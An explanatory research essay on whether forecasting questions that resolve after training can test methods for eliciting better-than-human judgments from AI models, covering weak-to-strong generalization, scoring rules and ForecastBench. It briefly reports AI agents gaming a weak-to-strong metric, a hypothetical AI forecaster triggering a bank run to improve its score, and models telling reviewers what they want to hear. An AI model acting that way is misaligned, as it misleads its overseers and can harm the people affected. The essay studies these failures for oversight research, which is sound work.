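# Testing whether AI models can be made to give better-than-human judgments, using events that resolve after training

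## Background: weak supervision, elicitation and forecasting questions

Elicitation means getting a language model to give answers based on what it already represents or can work out, rather than teaching it something new. Developers do this by wording prompts carefully, by training the model further on labelled examples, or by fitting a probe, a small classifier that reads an answer from the model's internal activations. To test these methods, researchers compare the resulting answers with an answer key, usually written by people. This comparison is sound as long as human knowledge exceeds the model's. Once the model's knowledge is greater, researchers will count an answer that improves on the key as an error and one that repeats a human mistake as a success.

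A forecasting question is about an event that has not happened yet, such as an election or a rocket launch, and the outcome later supplies the answer. If the event happens after the model's training cutoff, the date after which no data entered its training, neither the model nor the people who labelled its examples could have seen the answer. Developers state this date only approximately. Tests that use these questions draw on two separate lines of research, one on training strong models with poor labels and the other on scoring forecasts.

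### Why a test beyond human ability lacks a key

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) calls people "poor proxies for ground truth" (the correct answers) where a model surpasses them. Its main example is chess. Engines play far better than any human, and anyone can confirm this by counting wins. But when an engine recommends a particular move in a difficult position, no grandmaster can judge whether it is the best one.

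Many tasks lack even the overall result. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A reviewer who cannot follow the code cannot tell whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. Adding reviewers does not help if none of them can follow the code.

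Researchers can find some of a model's errors without knowing the right answers. Fluri and colleagues did this by looking for contradictions between a model's answers. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup should give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives a lower figure, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, whoever wins. The same approach exposed errors in Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine. In some positions, rotating or mirroring the board changed the engine's estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69%, even though this doesn't affect the game. These checks can find mistakes but can't confirm that an answer is right, because a model's wrong answers can be consistent with each other.

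Another substitute uses the answers that specialists can rule out. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) observes that an expert who cannot answer a question spanning several fields can often identify options that are definitely wrong. A heart specialist, for example, might rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. Researchers can use these exclusions to estimate a model's accuracy without a full answer key, but only on questions where human experts can still reliably rule out some options.

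### Weak supervisors on tasks with known answers

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, took a different route. They kept to tasks with known answers and handicapped the supervisor, so that a weak model stood in for the human and a much stronger model stood in for a future system beyond human ability. The experiment has three steps:

1. The researchers train a small model on part of the data, using the correct answers, and have it label the rest. Its predictions are the weak labels: training labels from a supervisor less accurate than the model they will train could be.
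2. They train a strong model, the student, on the weak labels alone.
3. They train a second copy of the strong model on the correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do with perfect supervision.

The student's score normally falls somewhere between the weak supervisor's score and the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) expresses where:

PGR = (student's score − weak supervisor's score) / (ceiling − weak supervisor's score)

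A student no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and a student that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1.

In one of their image experiments, the weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with an accuracy of 56.6%. The student was a linear classifier on top of a newer network that had learned from images without category labels. It reached 60.7% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 63.7% when trained on the correct ones. AlexNet's labels therefore produced 4.1 points of a possible 7.1-point improvement, a PGR of about 58%. With a stronger network as the student, accuracy rose to 64.2% with AlexNet's labels, but it rose further with the correct labels, to 74.9%, so the PGR fell to 41.5%. A more accurate student can have a lower PGR because PGR measures the share of the possible improvement that the weak labels produced.

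The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family. On a set of 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's level typically recovered about half the gap. Changing the training objective to reward the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels, raised the figure to nearly 80%. Results elsewhere were much poorer. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. Of the three kinds of task studied, this is the closest to how developers train assistants, so the successes on the language tasks are weak evidence by themselves that human labels would suffice for a model well beyond human level.

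Later work has reported higher PGRs. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported that two of them spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a chat preference task and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for 800 cumulative hours and reached 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same project, reports that when the team applied the best method to other tasks, it reached 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training set-up, the team found no improvement it could distinguish from noise.

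The agents also found ways to score well that had nothing to do with elicitation. On the mathematics task, one agent discovered that the most common answer to a problem tended to be right, so it ignored the weak teacher's labels and had the student always pick that answer. The team detected and disqualified such entries, but they show that a high PGR can come from a regularity in the test data. The team concluded that designing good evaluations had become the main bottleneck.

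All of these experiments need correct labels, which the researchers use to train the ceiling, to grade every model and, in most cases, to create the weak supervisor. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that nobody would have such labels for tasks that humans cannot evaluate. They also pointed out that their models were trained on a great deal of human text, which probably contained many of the test tasks in some form, including examples of people doing them well. Knowledge that no human has written down may be harder to draw out of a model.

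### Elicitation and learning a new skill

A model trained on millions of pages of Portuguese and English may reply to a Portuguese letter when the user wanted a translation. A few dozen examples of letters with their translations will correct this, because the model already knows Portuguese and only needs to learn which task the user wants. The same number of examples in a language absent from the training data would achieve almost nothing, because the model would have to learn the language itself.

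*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) tested both sides of this distinction with a method that uses no human labels. The model labels a set of examples itself, and an algorithm searches for the set of labels that the model can best predict from one another, subject to simple rules of logic (if A is better than B, then B is not better than A). To test the method's limits, the researchers built pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than chance, because the preference was arbitrary and the model had no way of knowing it.

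In another test, the model did better than people at picking which of two blog posts was written by a man, when the other was by a woman. Human annotators were right 60% of the time. The method reached 80%, which matched training on the correct answers and beat prompting the model with human labels. The experimenters could measure this better-than-human judgment because the bloggers had stated their own gender, which the annotators could not see. This is about as close as a conventional dataset comes to an answer key that goes beyond human ability. However, the human accuracy figure comes from five annotators and 100 test examples, the task is narrow, and the dataset dates from 2006, so the model may have seen some of the blogs in training.

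The distinction is harder to draw in weak-to-strong experiments. Burns and colleagues argued that a strong model should already have good representations of the tasks that matter, so the weak supervisor only has to bring them out. They suggested that training on weak labels makes concepts from earlier training more prominent inside the model. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyzes mathematically whether ordinary training steps could produce this effect in a simplified two-layer network. Burns and colleagues described the ceiling, intuitively, as everything the strong model knows, but the training on thousands of correct answers used to measure it may also teach the model new things. The ceiling would then overstate the model's latent knowledge, and the PGR would be too low.

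### Human simulation

A student trained on human labels can learn to give its own best answer, or it can learn to predict what the human labeller would say, which is called human simulation. The two strategies give the same answer when the labeller is right, but simulation fits the labels better when the labeller is wrong. Training therefore favours simulation to the extent that the labeller's errors follow a pattern the student can learn. Burns and colleagues noted that, with unlimited data, plain training on weak labels should end in perfect imitation and a performance gap recovered (PGR) of zero.

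They saw this begin to happen in practice. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's mistakes, sometimes before it had gone through the data once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have added 15 percentage points of PGR, but this isn't a legitimate method because finding that moment requires the correct answers.

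To test an extreme case of imitation, the researchers added a sentence to every prompt giving the weak supervisor's opinion, so the student only had to copy it. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence-rewarding objective. In a separate experiment, they made imitation impossible by replacing the supervisor's errors with random ones at the same rate. The student then became much more accurate than its labels, since random errors tend to cancel out over many examples. The labels were equally accurate in both versions of that experiment, so the difference came from whether the student could predict the errors.

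This matters for any test with real human labels. In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes, but those supervisors were small models, and nothing in the students' earlier training had prepared them to imitate small models. Language models are, however, trained extensively to predict what people write. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that their results might be too optimistic for this reason. A model trained on human forecasts could likewise become very good at predicting what the forecasters will say while predicting events no better than they do. Researchers can use PGR to measure whether this has occurred once the events have happened.

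Collin Burns described the evaluation problem in 2022, a year before the weak-to-strong experiments. He imagined a language model trained to predict news articles from their publication dates, which becomes very good at predicting future articles. He argued that such a model would in an important sense understand the world better than people do, yet nobody knew, even in principle, how to recover what it believed. Burns had just helped develop a method for finding truth-like features in a model's activations without labels, but he thought researchers were "bottlenecked on good evaluation setups" for testing whether it could recover superhuman knowledge. He used the news example to explain the problem and did not propose it as a test. But the outcomes of future events eventually become known, and a forecasting question specifies in advance what would count as a correct prediction.

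### A forecasting question from writing to resolution

People have been answering such questions for years on platforms such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, and on prediction markets such as Polymarket. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, collected tens of thousands of them and printed this one as a sample:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
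| Question | Will Starship achieve liftoff before Monday, May 1st, 2023? |
| Background | SpaceX received a launch licence on April 14th. A frozen valve stopped an attempt on April 17th, and the company planned to retry within days. |
| Resolution criteria | Yes if Starship leaves the launchpad intact and under its own power before 11:59pm Eastern Time on April 30th |
| Opened | April 17th, 2023 |
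| Closing date | April 30th, 2023 |
| Resolved | April 20th, 2023: Yes |

People could disagree about what counts as "achieve liftoff", so the resolution criteria require the rocket to leave the launchpad intact and under its own power, which leaves much less room for dispute. A rocket that exploded a minute after leaving the pad would still count as a Yes. Resolution means settling the question by these criteria. This question resolved ten days before the deadline, as soon as the rocket had flown.

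Between opening and resolution, forecasters submit probabilities and may revise them as news comes in. The platform combines these forecasts into a crowd prediction. A forecast's horizon is the time between when it is made and when the question resolves. For example, if a forecaster submits a probability on April 18th and the question resolves on April 20th, the horizon is two days.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a continuously updated benchmark that takes some of its questions from markets and generates others automatically by filling in templates with public data. A typical generated question is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a certain date. The planned horizons for such questions run from seven days to ten years.

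Researchers can use these questions in prospective tests or backtests. In a prospective test, such as ForecastBench, they record forecasts before the outcomes exist. In a backtest, they use questions that have already resolved and try to restrict the model to earlier information. Halawi and colleagues chose questions that opened after their models' cutoffs and retrieved only news articles from before a simulated forecast date. A backtest gives results immediately, but they are less reliable if later information reaches the model.

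### Scoring a forecast

A single outcome rarely proves a probability right or wrong. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain and it rains, that does not discredit the forecaster. Researchers therefore score each forecast with a rule that rewards accuracy on average, and compare forecasters over many questions.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Lower scores are better. The forecast of 0.8 on the Starship question, which resolved Yes, scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the question had resolved No, the forecast would have scored (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question always scores 0.25, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for a forecaster with no information. The human crowd averaged 0.149 on the test questions that Halawi and colleagues used.

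The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is again better, though some researchers leave off the minus sign, so that higher is better. The forecast of 0.8 scores −ln(0.8) = 0.223 after a Yes. After a No, it scores −ln(0.2) = 1.609, because it gave No a probability of 0.2.

| Forecast | Brier if Yes | Brier if No | Logarithmic if Yes | Logarithmic if No |
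|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.223 | 1.609 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.605 |

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ mainly in how they penalize confident mistakes. A Brier score cannot exceed 1, but a logarithmic score grows without limit as the forecaster approaches certainty in the wrong answer. If an event doesn't happen, the penalty for having given it a probability of 0.99 rather than 0.8 is about one and a half times as large under the Brier score and nearly three times as large under the logarithmic score. A single confident mistake can therefore dominate the average logarithmic score on a small set of questions.

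Both rules are strictly proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting the probability they actually believe. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the true probability of a Yes is p and the forecaster reports f, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when f equals p. The remaining term, p(1 − p), is error that no forecaster could remove without better information about the event. If the true probability is 0.8, reporting 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.16, all of it from the second term, and reporting 1 worsens the expected score to 0.20.

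## The argument from resolved events, premise by premise

The argument for testing elicitation on future events has five premises:

1. When they gave their answers, neither the model nor the people who labelled its training examples had the outcome.
2. A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to the best probability available at the time.
3. The human forecasts in the comparison are the best that people can do.
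4. A method that beats those forecasts has therefore drawn out more than human simulation.
5. A method that works on forecasts will also work on claims that never resolve.

Premises 1 to 4 are only about forecasting. If they hold, a researcher can show that a method got better-than-human forecasts out of a model. Premise 5, which has the least evidence behind it, extends the result to questions such as whether a piece of code is safe to run. These are the questions on which people overseeing AI systems would most need better-than-human judgment.

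### An answer key that nobody could have seen

An answer key written by people can contain the same mistakes as the training labels, but an election result doesn't depend on what forecasters believed. If they all misjudged the race in the same way, a model that judged it better will get a better score.

The test works only if the model doesn't already know how the events turned out. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that developers' stated training cutoffs and search engines' date limits are unreliable, so a supposed forecast may be partly recall.

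Premise 1 also doesn't specify what other evidence each side has, such as polls before an election. The comparison is fair only if both sides have the same evidence. If the labellers forecast on Monday and the model forecasts on Friday after reading the week's news, the model may win because of the news. A test of elicitation therefore has to match the forecast dates and, as far as possible, the documents available to each side.

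### Outcome, best probability and credence

Calling resolved events "ground truth" is ambiguous, because in forecasting the phrase could refer to the outcome, the best probability given the evidence, or the model's own credence (the probability it actually gives the event). None of these has to equal the probability that the model reports. The table shows how they could all differ for a bill that legislators will vote on next week.

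| Quantity | Example | What a researcher can learn from resolutions |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The bill fails (0) | The outcome itself |
| Best probability given the evidence | 0.70 | How close the reports come to it, on average over many questions |
| The model's credence | 0.85 | Nothing directly |
| The model's report | 0.65 | Its score |

The best probability for an event depends on what evidence the forecaster has. Suppose the public evidence supports 0.70, but a party official has privately counted the votes. A favourable count would raise the probability to 0.95, and an unfavourable one would lower it to 0.20. If the count has a two-in-three chance of being favourable, 0.70 is still right for everyone who hasn't seen it. A perfect forecaster would have an expected Brier score of 0.21 with only the public evidence and 0.085 after seeing the count. The official would therefore score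 much better than the public without having better judgment.

The model's credence is harder to determine, and some researchers doubt that language models have credences at all. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether one number, inferred from some of a model's answers about a case, could predict its other answers about that case. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and predicting which version of a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. They asked 16 questions about each case, including requests for a probability, yes-or-no decisions and offers of a bet.

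For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of held-out answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Asking one of the best models for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance that the researchers got by combining its other answers. A capable model's stated probability therefore carries most of the information about whatever number governs its other answers. In weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer guide.

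However, that number may not be the model's best estimate of the truth. Smolin and Wilder inferred it entirely from the model's answers and tied its scale to the probabilities the model stated. A model that imitated a typical doctor in all 16 answers would look just as coherent, and the inferred number would be the imagined doctor's credence. The researchers also found that a model's credence could change as it reasoned. They had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in those probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning came before. A model's credence about one question may therefore differ between runs.

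A good forecasting score doesn't show that the report matches any of them. Suppose a model is overconfident, so that events to which it gives a credence of 0.85 happen only 70% of the time. If it reports 0.85, its expected Brier score is 0.2325. If training on outcomes teaches it to report 0.70 in these cases, its expected score improves to 0.21, even though its report no longer matches its credence. A researcher who saw only the scores couldn't tell whether the credence had changed too.

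This matters because honesty depends on the model's credence. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as generating statements that the model believes to be false. Anthropic describes a benchmark, MASK, that also separates honesty from accuracy. Testers ask for the model's belief in a neutral context, then apply pressure and check whether the model contradicts itself. This compares two of the model's own statements, so it doesn't require knowing the outcome. Forecasting tests measure accuracy, so they can show that a model's reports are better than people's, but a model could pass while systematically reporting something other than its credence.

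### What a proper scoring rule rewards

In 1950, the meteorologist Glenn Brier became the first to look for a scoring rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025). Under his rule, reporting f when the true probability is p adds (f − p)² to the expected penalty, so the best report is p. Waghmare and Ziegel also give a general version for forecasters with evidence. A scoring rule is strictly proper exactly when only the forecaster who reports the event's probability given that evidence always gets the best expected score. Premise 2 is true in this sense.

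A single outcome can favour the worse forecast. Suppose the best available probability that the bill passes is 0.70. Ana reports 0.70 and Ben reports 0.40. The bill fails, so Ben scores better, with 0.16 against Ana's 0.49. But Ana gave the probability that the evidence supported, and her expected score was 0.21, against 0.30 for Ben. The difference is (0.40 − 0.70)², or 0.09. If they make the same forecasts on ten independent votes like this one, Ana will come out ahead if at least six bills pass, which leaves a 15% chance that Ben will win.

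Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write that proper scoring rules encourage forecasters to make careful assessments and to be honest. This incentive applies to forecasters who want the best expected score and work it out from their own beliefs, as a person competing for a prize might. Grading a finished model gives it no incentive. Training a model on its scores moves its reports towards the frequencies with which events happen, which can take them further from the model's credence, as in the case of the overconfident model.

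Propriety also gives no guarantee about how two imperfect forecasters will rank. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can order them differently, even with unlimited data. For example, suppose the best probability is 0.90 on every question in a set. A model always reports 0.99 and the human crowd always reports 0.80:

| Forecaster | Report | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
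|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.99 | 0.098 | 0.470 |
| Crowd | 0.80 | 0.100 | 0.362 |

Lower is better in both columns, so the model beats the crowd under the Brier score and loses under the logarithmic score. More questions would not resolve this disagreement, because the two rules penalize different mistakes. Researchers who choose the rule after seeing the results may therefore also be choosing the winner. A claim of better-than-human forecasting is better supported if the researchers fixed the rule in advance or if the result holds under several rules.

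Ranking forecasters by score can also reward gambling. Paleka and colleagues describe someone forecasting 2025 American politics in 2023, when the presidential election looks like a coin toss. Suppose the winner determines the answers to 100 questions. A forecaster who answers 0.5 throughout will score 0.25. A gambler who picks a winner and answers every question with certainty will score either 0 or 1, with an average of 0.5. The gambler's expected score is twice as bad, consistent with a proper scoring rule, but the gambler has a 50% chance of a perfect score and first place. If researchers try many elicitation methods on one set of related questions and report the best, they may be rewarding this kind of gamble.

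### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

Premise 2 also assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. The computer scientist John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, when he set out the modern definition of a proper scoring rule. Public forecasts can violate it, as when a prediction of heavy traffic sends drivers onto other roads.

In some cases, no forecast can be correct, because announcing it changes the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example about Covid-19. If a forecaster announces a probability above 0.5 that there will be many cases, the government imposes social distancing and there are few. If the forecaster announces 0.5 or less, the government does nothing and there are many.

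In other cases an honest forecast exists, but a different one scores better. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability p, the probability of a run becomes

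p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The announcement is accurate only at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The Brier scores for these and two other announcements work out as follows:

| Announced probability | Resulting probability of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.078 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.240 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.090 |
| 1.00 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

Announcing that a run is certain gives the best expected score because the announcement, though slightly inaccurate, makes the outcome highly predictable. An AI that cared only about its expected Brier score would make this announcement and probably cause the run, even though it could have honestly announced 10%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence events, the best-scoring report almost never matches the forecaster's belief. Chan (2022), in *Scoring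 Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, likewise found that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating events, and constructed a simple class of rules that removes this incentive in his model.

Boeken and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts. In the Covid example, a forecaster can say that there will be many cases without social distancing and few with it. Both forecasts are correct whatever the government does in response. But the government either imposes distancing or doesn't, so only one forecast will resolve.

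An easier solution for an elicitation test is to keep the model's forecasts secret until the questions resolve. Human forecasts on public platforms and markets are visible to everyone, so they may occasionally have influenced an outcome. That possibility is a reason to leave out questions about markets or policies that react to forecasts, but it hardly matters for a question about the number of protests in Niger.

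### Beating the best human forecasts

Suppose the human forecasts in a test have an average Brier score of 0.150, and a student trained on them scores 0.140 on new questions. A model that exactly reproduced those people's forecasts would have scored 0.150, so the student can't have been exactly reproducing them. According to Premise 4, the difference comes from knowledge that people didn't have or didn't use.

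The student may instead have simulated a better forecaster than the ones it was compared with. Language models train on text by excellent forecasters as well as casual ones, so a student trained on the guesses of casual users might beat them by predicting what an expert would say, which is still human simulation. Premise 3 is meant to exclude this possibility, and whether it does depends heavily on whether the student is compared with an ordinary crowd, a market or superforecasters (people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments).

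Even if the people in the comparison are the best available, the student may have beaten them by averaging out their random errors, without knowing anything they didn't. It may also have had more evidence. Researchers can rule out a difference in evidence by giving the student and the people the same evidence, but they need a separate test to rule out averaging.

A model can also see human forecasts directly. Paleka and colleagues mention a question on the platform Manifold Markets about whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023. A model with access to those pages could copy the market's probability and match its accuracy. Matching human forecasters is therefore weak evidence of independent judgment. Copying alone cannot explain a better score than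 the market's if the copied forecast and the one used for comparison date from the same time.

Even a real improvement may come from a small part of the test. If the student improves on people by 0.05 on a fifth of the questions and simulates them on the rest, its average score improves by 0.01, from 0.150 to 0.140. Those questions might be about exchange rates or temperatures, where a simple statistical calculation beats intuition. The result would be better than human, but it would be little evidence of how well the model judges political events. Researchers can check for this by reporting scores separately for each kind of question.

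When a student fails to beat people, its score alone isn't enough to explain why. Suppose the student and the human forecasts both score 0.150. If the ceiling from training on outcomes is 0.120, the model was capable of better forecasts, and training on human labels failed to bring them out. The PGR is then zero. If the ceiling is also 0.150, there was no gap to recover, and the PGR is undefined. The model may have no more information about these events than people do. Failure is therefore evidence against an elicitation method only when the ceiling is clearly better than the human score.

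### From forecasts to claims that never resolve

The main objection to premise 5 is that forecasting doesn't need elicitation from weak labels, because a developer can wait for the outcomes and train on those. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes a way to do this with events that have already happened. The model sees only information from before the forecast date, predicts whether the event will occur, and receives a reward based solely on how the event resolved. Outcomes supply evidence that an AI judge can't get by re-examining the information the forecaster already had.

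Waiting won't settle most of the claims that matter for overseeing AI systems. A program can contain a dangerous flaw for years before anyone triggers it. If a reviewer rejects a plan, nobody finds out what the plan would have done. If the reviewer approves a dangerous plan, people may learn that it was dangerous only when it causes the damage the review was supposed to prevent.

A researcher could replace such a claim with a question that does resolve, such as whether anyone will report a serious vulnerability in a piece of software within 90 days. But the answer will be No both for safe software and for unsafe software that nobody examined closely. A model can forecast the answer well by predicting how much attention the software will get, without reporting whether it is safe.

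*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* makes a similar point about explanations, using the example of a world that has machine learning but has never discovered Newton's laws. People there train a network on a few hundred days of planetary observations, and it predicts the planets' positions very accurately. They can check every prediction, but they still don't have the laws of motion. A forecasting test can likewise show that a model predicts events well without showing that anyone can get it to report the facts behind its predictions.

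Training on outcomes may also teach a model the wrong habit, which is to give whatever answer will be marked correct. This leads to accurate probabilities when events resolve the forecasts, but when the only check is a human reviewer, it leads to the answer the reviewer will accept. *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* calls this the "instrumental policy" and describes it as telling humans what they want to hear. Good performance during training on outcomes would not reveal the habit, because an honest model would make the same forecasts.

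Researchers can answer this objection by withholding the outcomes from the student model and using them only to grade it. The student then learns from human forecasts alone, just as a student learning to judge code would have to learn from human reviewers alone. The fact that an answer will eventually exist doesn't affect the student's training if the student never receives it. Researchers do need outcomes to train the separate copy that sets the ceiling, but they don't give those outcomes to the student.

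*Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* proposes the same kind of design for translation. A model that has learned to predict both English and French text should also have learned a good deal about what French sentences mean. The researchers train it to answer English questions about French grammar and the literal meanings of words, but give it no correct answers about tone, such as whether a speaker sounds angry. Bilingual speakers then grade its answers about tone. Because some categories of question may be harder than others, the post suggests comparing models trained with and without answers for the same category. In forecasting, comparing the student with the ceiling controls for this difference in difficulty.

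The proposal also allows an intermediate test of premise 5. Researchers could train a model on the outcomes of questions about sport and economics, withhold the outcomes of questions about elections, and see whether its election forecasts also improve. The post's author guessed that training on two categories alone would not improve forecasts in a third, but that improvement would be more likely if the researchers also rewarded plausible answers in the third. Even then, the author put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%.

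Withholding outcomes makes the training conditions alike, but the questions remain different. The post raises this worry about its own example. Honest answers about French sentences are close to text that models have already seen, which may make honesty easier to learn there than on tasks no human understands. Forecasting has a similar advantage, because news articles constantly report what happened, and learning to predict them directly encourages a model to represent which events are likely. Text rarely contains a correct verdict on whether a new and extremely complicated program hides a flaw. A method might therefore succeed with forecasts, where the relevant knowledge is easier to elicit, and still fail with code.

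Forecasting, unlike the French example, resembles the hard cases in that no human knew the answer at the time. But people can still understand a question about an election and judge whether a forecast is reasonable. When a program is too complicated for any reviewer to follow, people may not be able to do even that, and their labels could be much worse than human forecasts.

There is little evidence that success on resolved events carries over to other kinds of questions. Paleka and colleagues see little sign so far that performance on current forecasting benchmarks carries over even to forecasting in general, partly because the benchmark questions reflect what competitive forecasters find interesting. Elicitation methods have also transferred unevenly between ordinary tasks with known answers. For example, the best method found by Wen, Qiu and colleagues' AI agents recovered much less of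 the gap on coding than on chat preferences.

Failure on forecasts is more informative than success, provided that the ceiling shows the model could have done better. Such a failure would mean that training on human labels led the model to simulate human judgment, even though it had learned from years of news how events turn out. Anyone using the same method to judge code would then need a specific reason to expect a better result, because the model has probably had less practice judging code and the human labels may be worse.

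## Which human forecasters have to be beaten

A model can forecast better than one group of people and worse than another, so anyone claiming better-than-human forecasting has to say which people the model beat. The strictest standard, set by Premise 3, is the best forecasts that people can make. Researchers have compared models with several kinds of human forecast, and a model can beat any of them for reasons other than better judgment.

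| Human forecast | Where it comes from | How a model could beat it without better judgment |
|---|---|---|
| One forecaster | A single person's probability | By averaging several people's opinions |
| Public median | The middle forecast of a few dozen people with no forecasting record | By imitating a skilled forecaster |
| Superforecaster median | The middle forecast of several people with top records | By reading more, or by forecasting later |
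| Market price | The price of a bet that pays 1 if the event happens, read as a probability | By using news that arrived after the researchers recorded the price |

A single forecaster is the easiest to beat, because averaging removes some of people's errors. Suppose five people give an event probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the event happens. Their Brier scores average 0.11, but the average of their forecasts, 0.7, scores 0.09. The same relationship holds for any set of forecasts:

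score of the average forecast = average of the individual scores − variance of the forecasts

In this example the variance is 0.02. The more people disagree, the more they gain from averaging their forecasts, even if none of them learns anything new. A student trained on many people's forecasts can get the same benefit by predicting the average, so it should beat a typical labeller. Halawi and colleagues therefore compared their system with the whole crowd. They cited evidence from Metaculus that combining everyone's forecasts is consistently more accurate than combining only those of the best 5 to 30 forecasters.

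Superforecasters are harder to beat than the public. According to the Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead. Market prices can also be hard to beat, because anyone who knows better can profit by trading, and the trades move the price. This works poorly if few people trade.

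### How ForecastBench compares people with models

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench and releases new questions every two weeks. By October 2025, each round had 500 questions. Half are market questions taken from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One example is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Software generates the other half, called dataset questions, from sources such as Wikipedia and Yahoo Finance. One of these was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular world record a month later. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

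Karger and colleagues collected the human forecasts in July 2024. They recruited 500 members of the public, who each spent an hour on 20 questions from a set of 200, producing an average of 49 forecasts per question. They also recruited 39 superforecasters for nine days. Each began with 20 questions alone, and about halfway through they could all see one another's forecasts, discuss them and answer more questions. The superforecaster median therefore comes from few forecasts, an average of eight per question and sometimes only three.

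Later models answered different questions from the 2024 forecasters, and these may have been easier or harder, so the two groups' raw Brier scores are not comparable. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) describes the adjustment that FRI now makes. For a market question, FRI uses the market's own Brier score as the measure of difficulty and subtracts it from the forecaster's score. A forecaster who scores 0.05 where the market scored 0.08 gets an adjusted score of −0.03. FRI then adds a constant so that the results look like ordinary Brier scores.

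Dataset questions have no market price, so FRI instead uses a statistical model that treats each score as the sum of one number for the forecaster and another for the question, and estimates all of these numbers together. If one AI model answered the same questions as the superforecasters in 2024 and the same questions as a newer AI model in 2025, its scores allow an indirect comparison between the newer model and the superforecasters.

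FRI also keeps two main leaderboards. The baseline leaderboard is for models without tools or market prices. The tournament leaderboard allows any enhancement, including web search and combining several models. Its entrants receive the market price from the day FRI compiled the questions, usually ten days before forecasts are due. Most claims about superforecasters refer to the tournament leaderboard.

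### From trailing the crowd to likely parity

In early 2024, the best language model that Halawi and colleagues tested without access to news scored 0.208, against 0.149 for the human crowd. They then built a system that searched for news, reasoned about it and averaged several forecasts, which scored 0.179. On the roughly half of forecasts where the crowd was unsure, with a prediction between 0.3 and 0.7, the system did slightly better than the crowd, scoring 0.238 against 0.240. The lead grew to 0.240 against 0.247 on the 22% of forecasts where the question had also opened fairly recently and the system had found at least five relevant articles. These last four scores are all close to the 0.25 of an uninformed forecast, and even the wider lead is not much larger than the standard errors.

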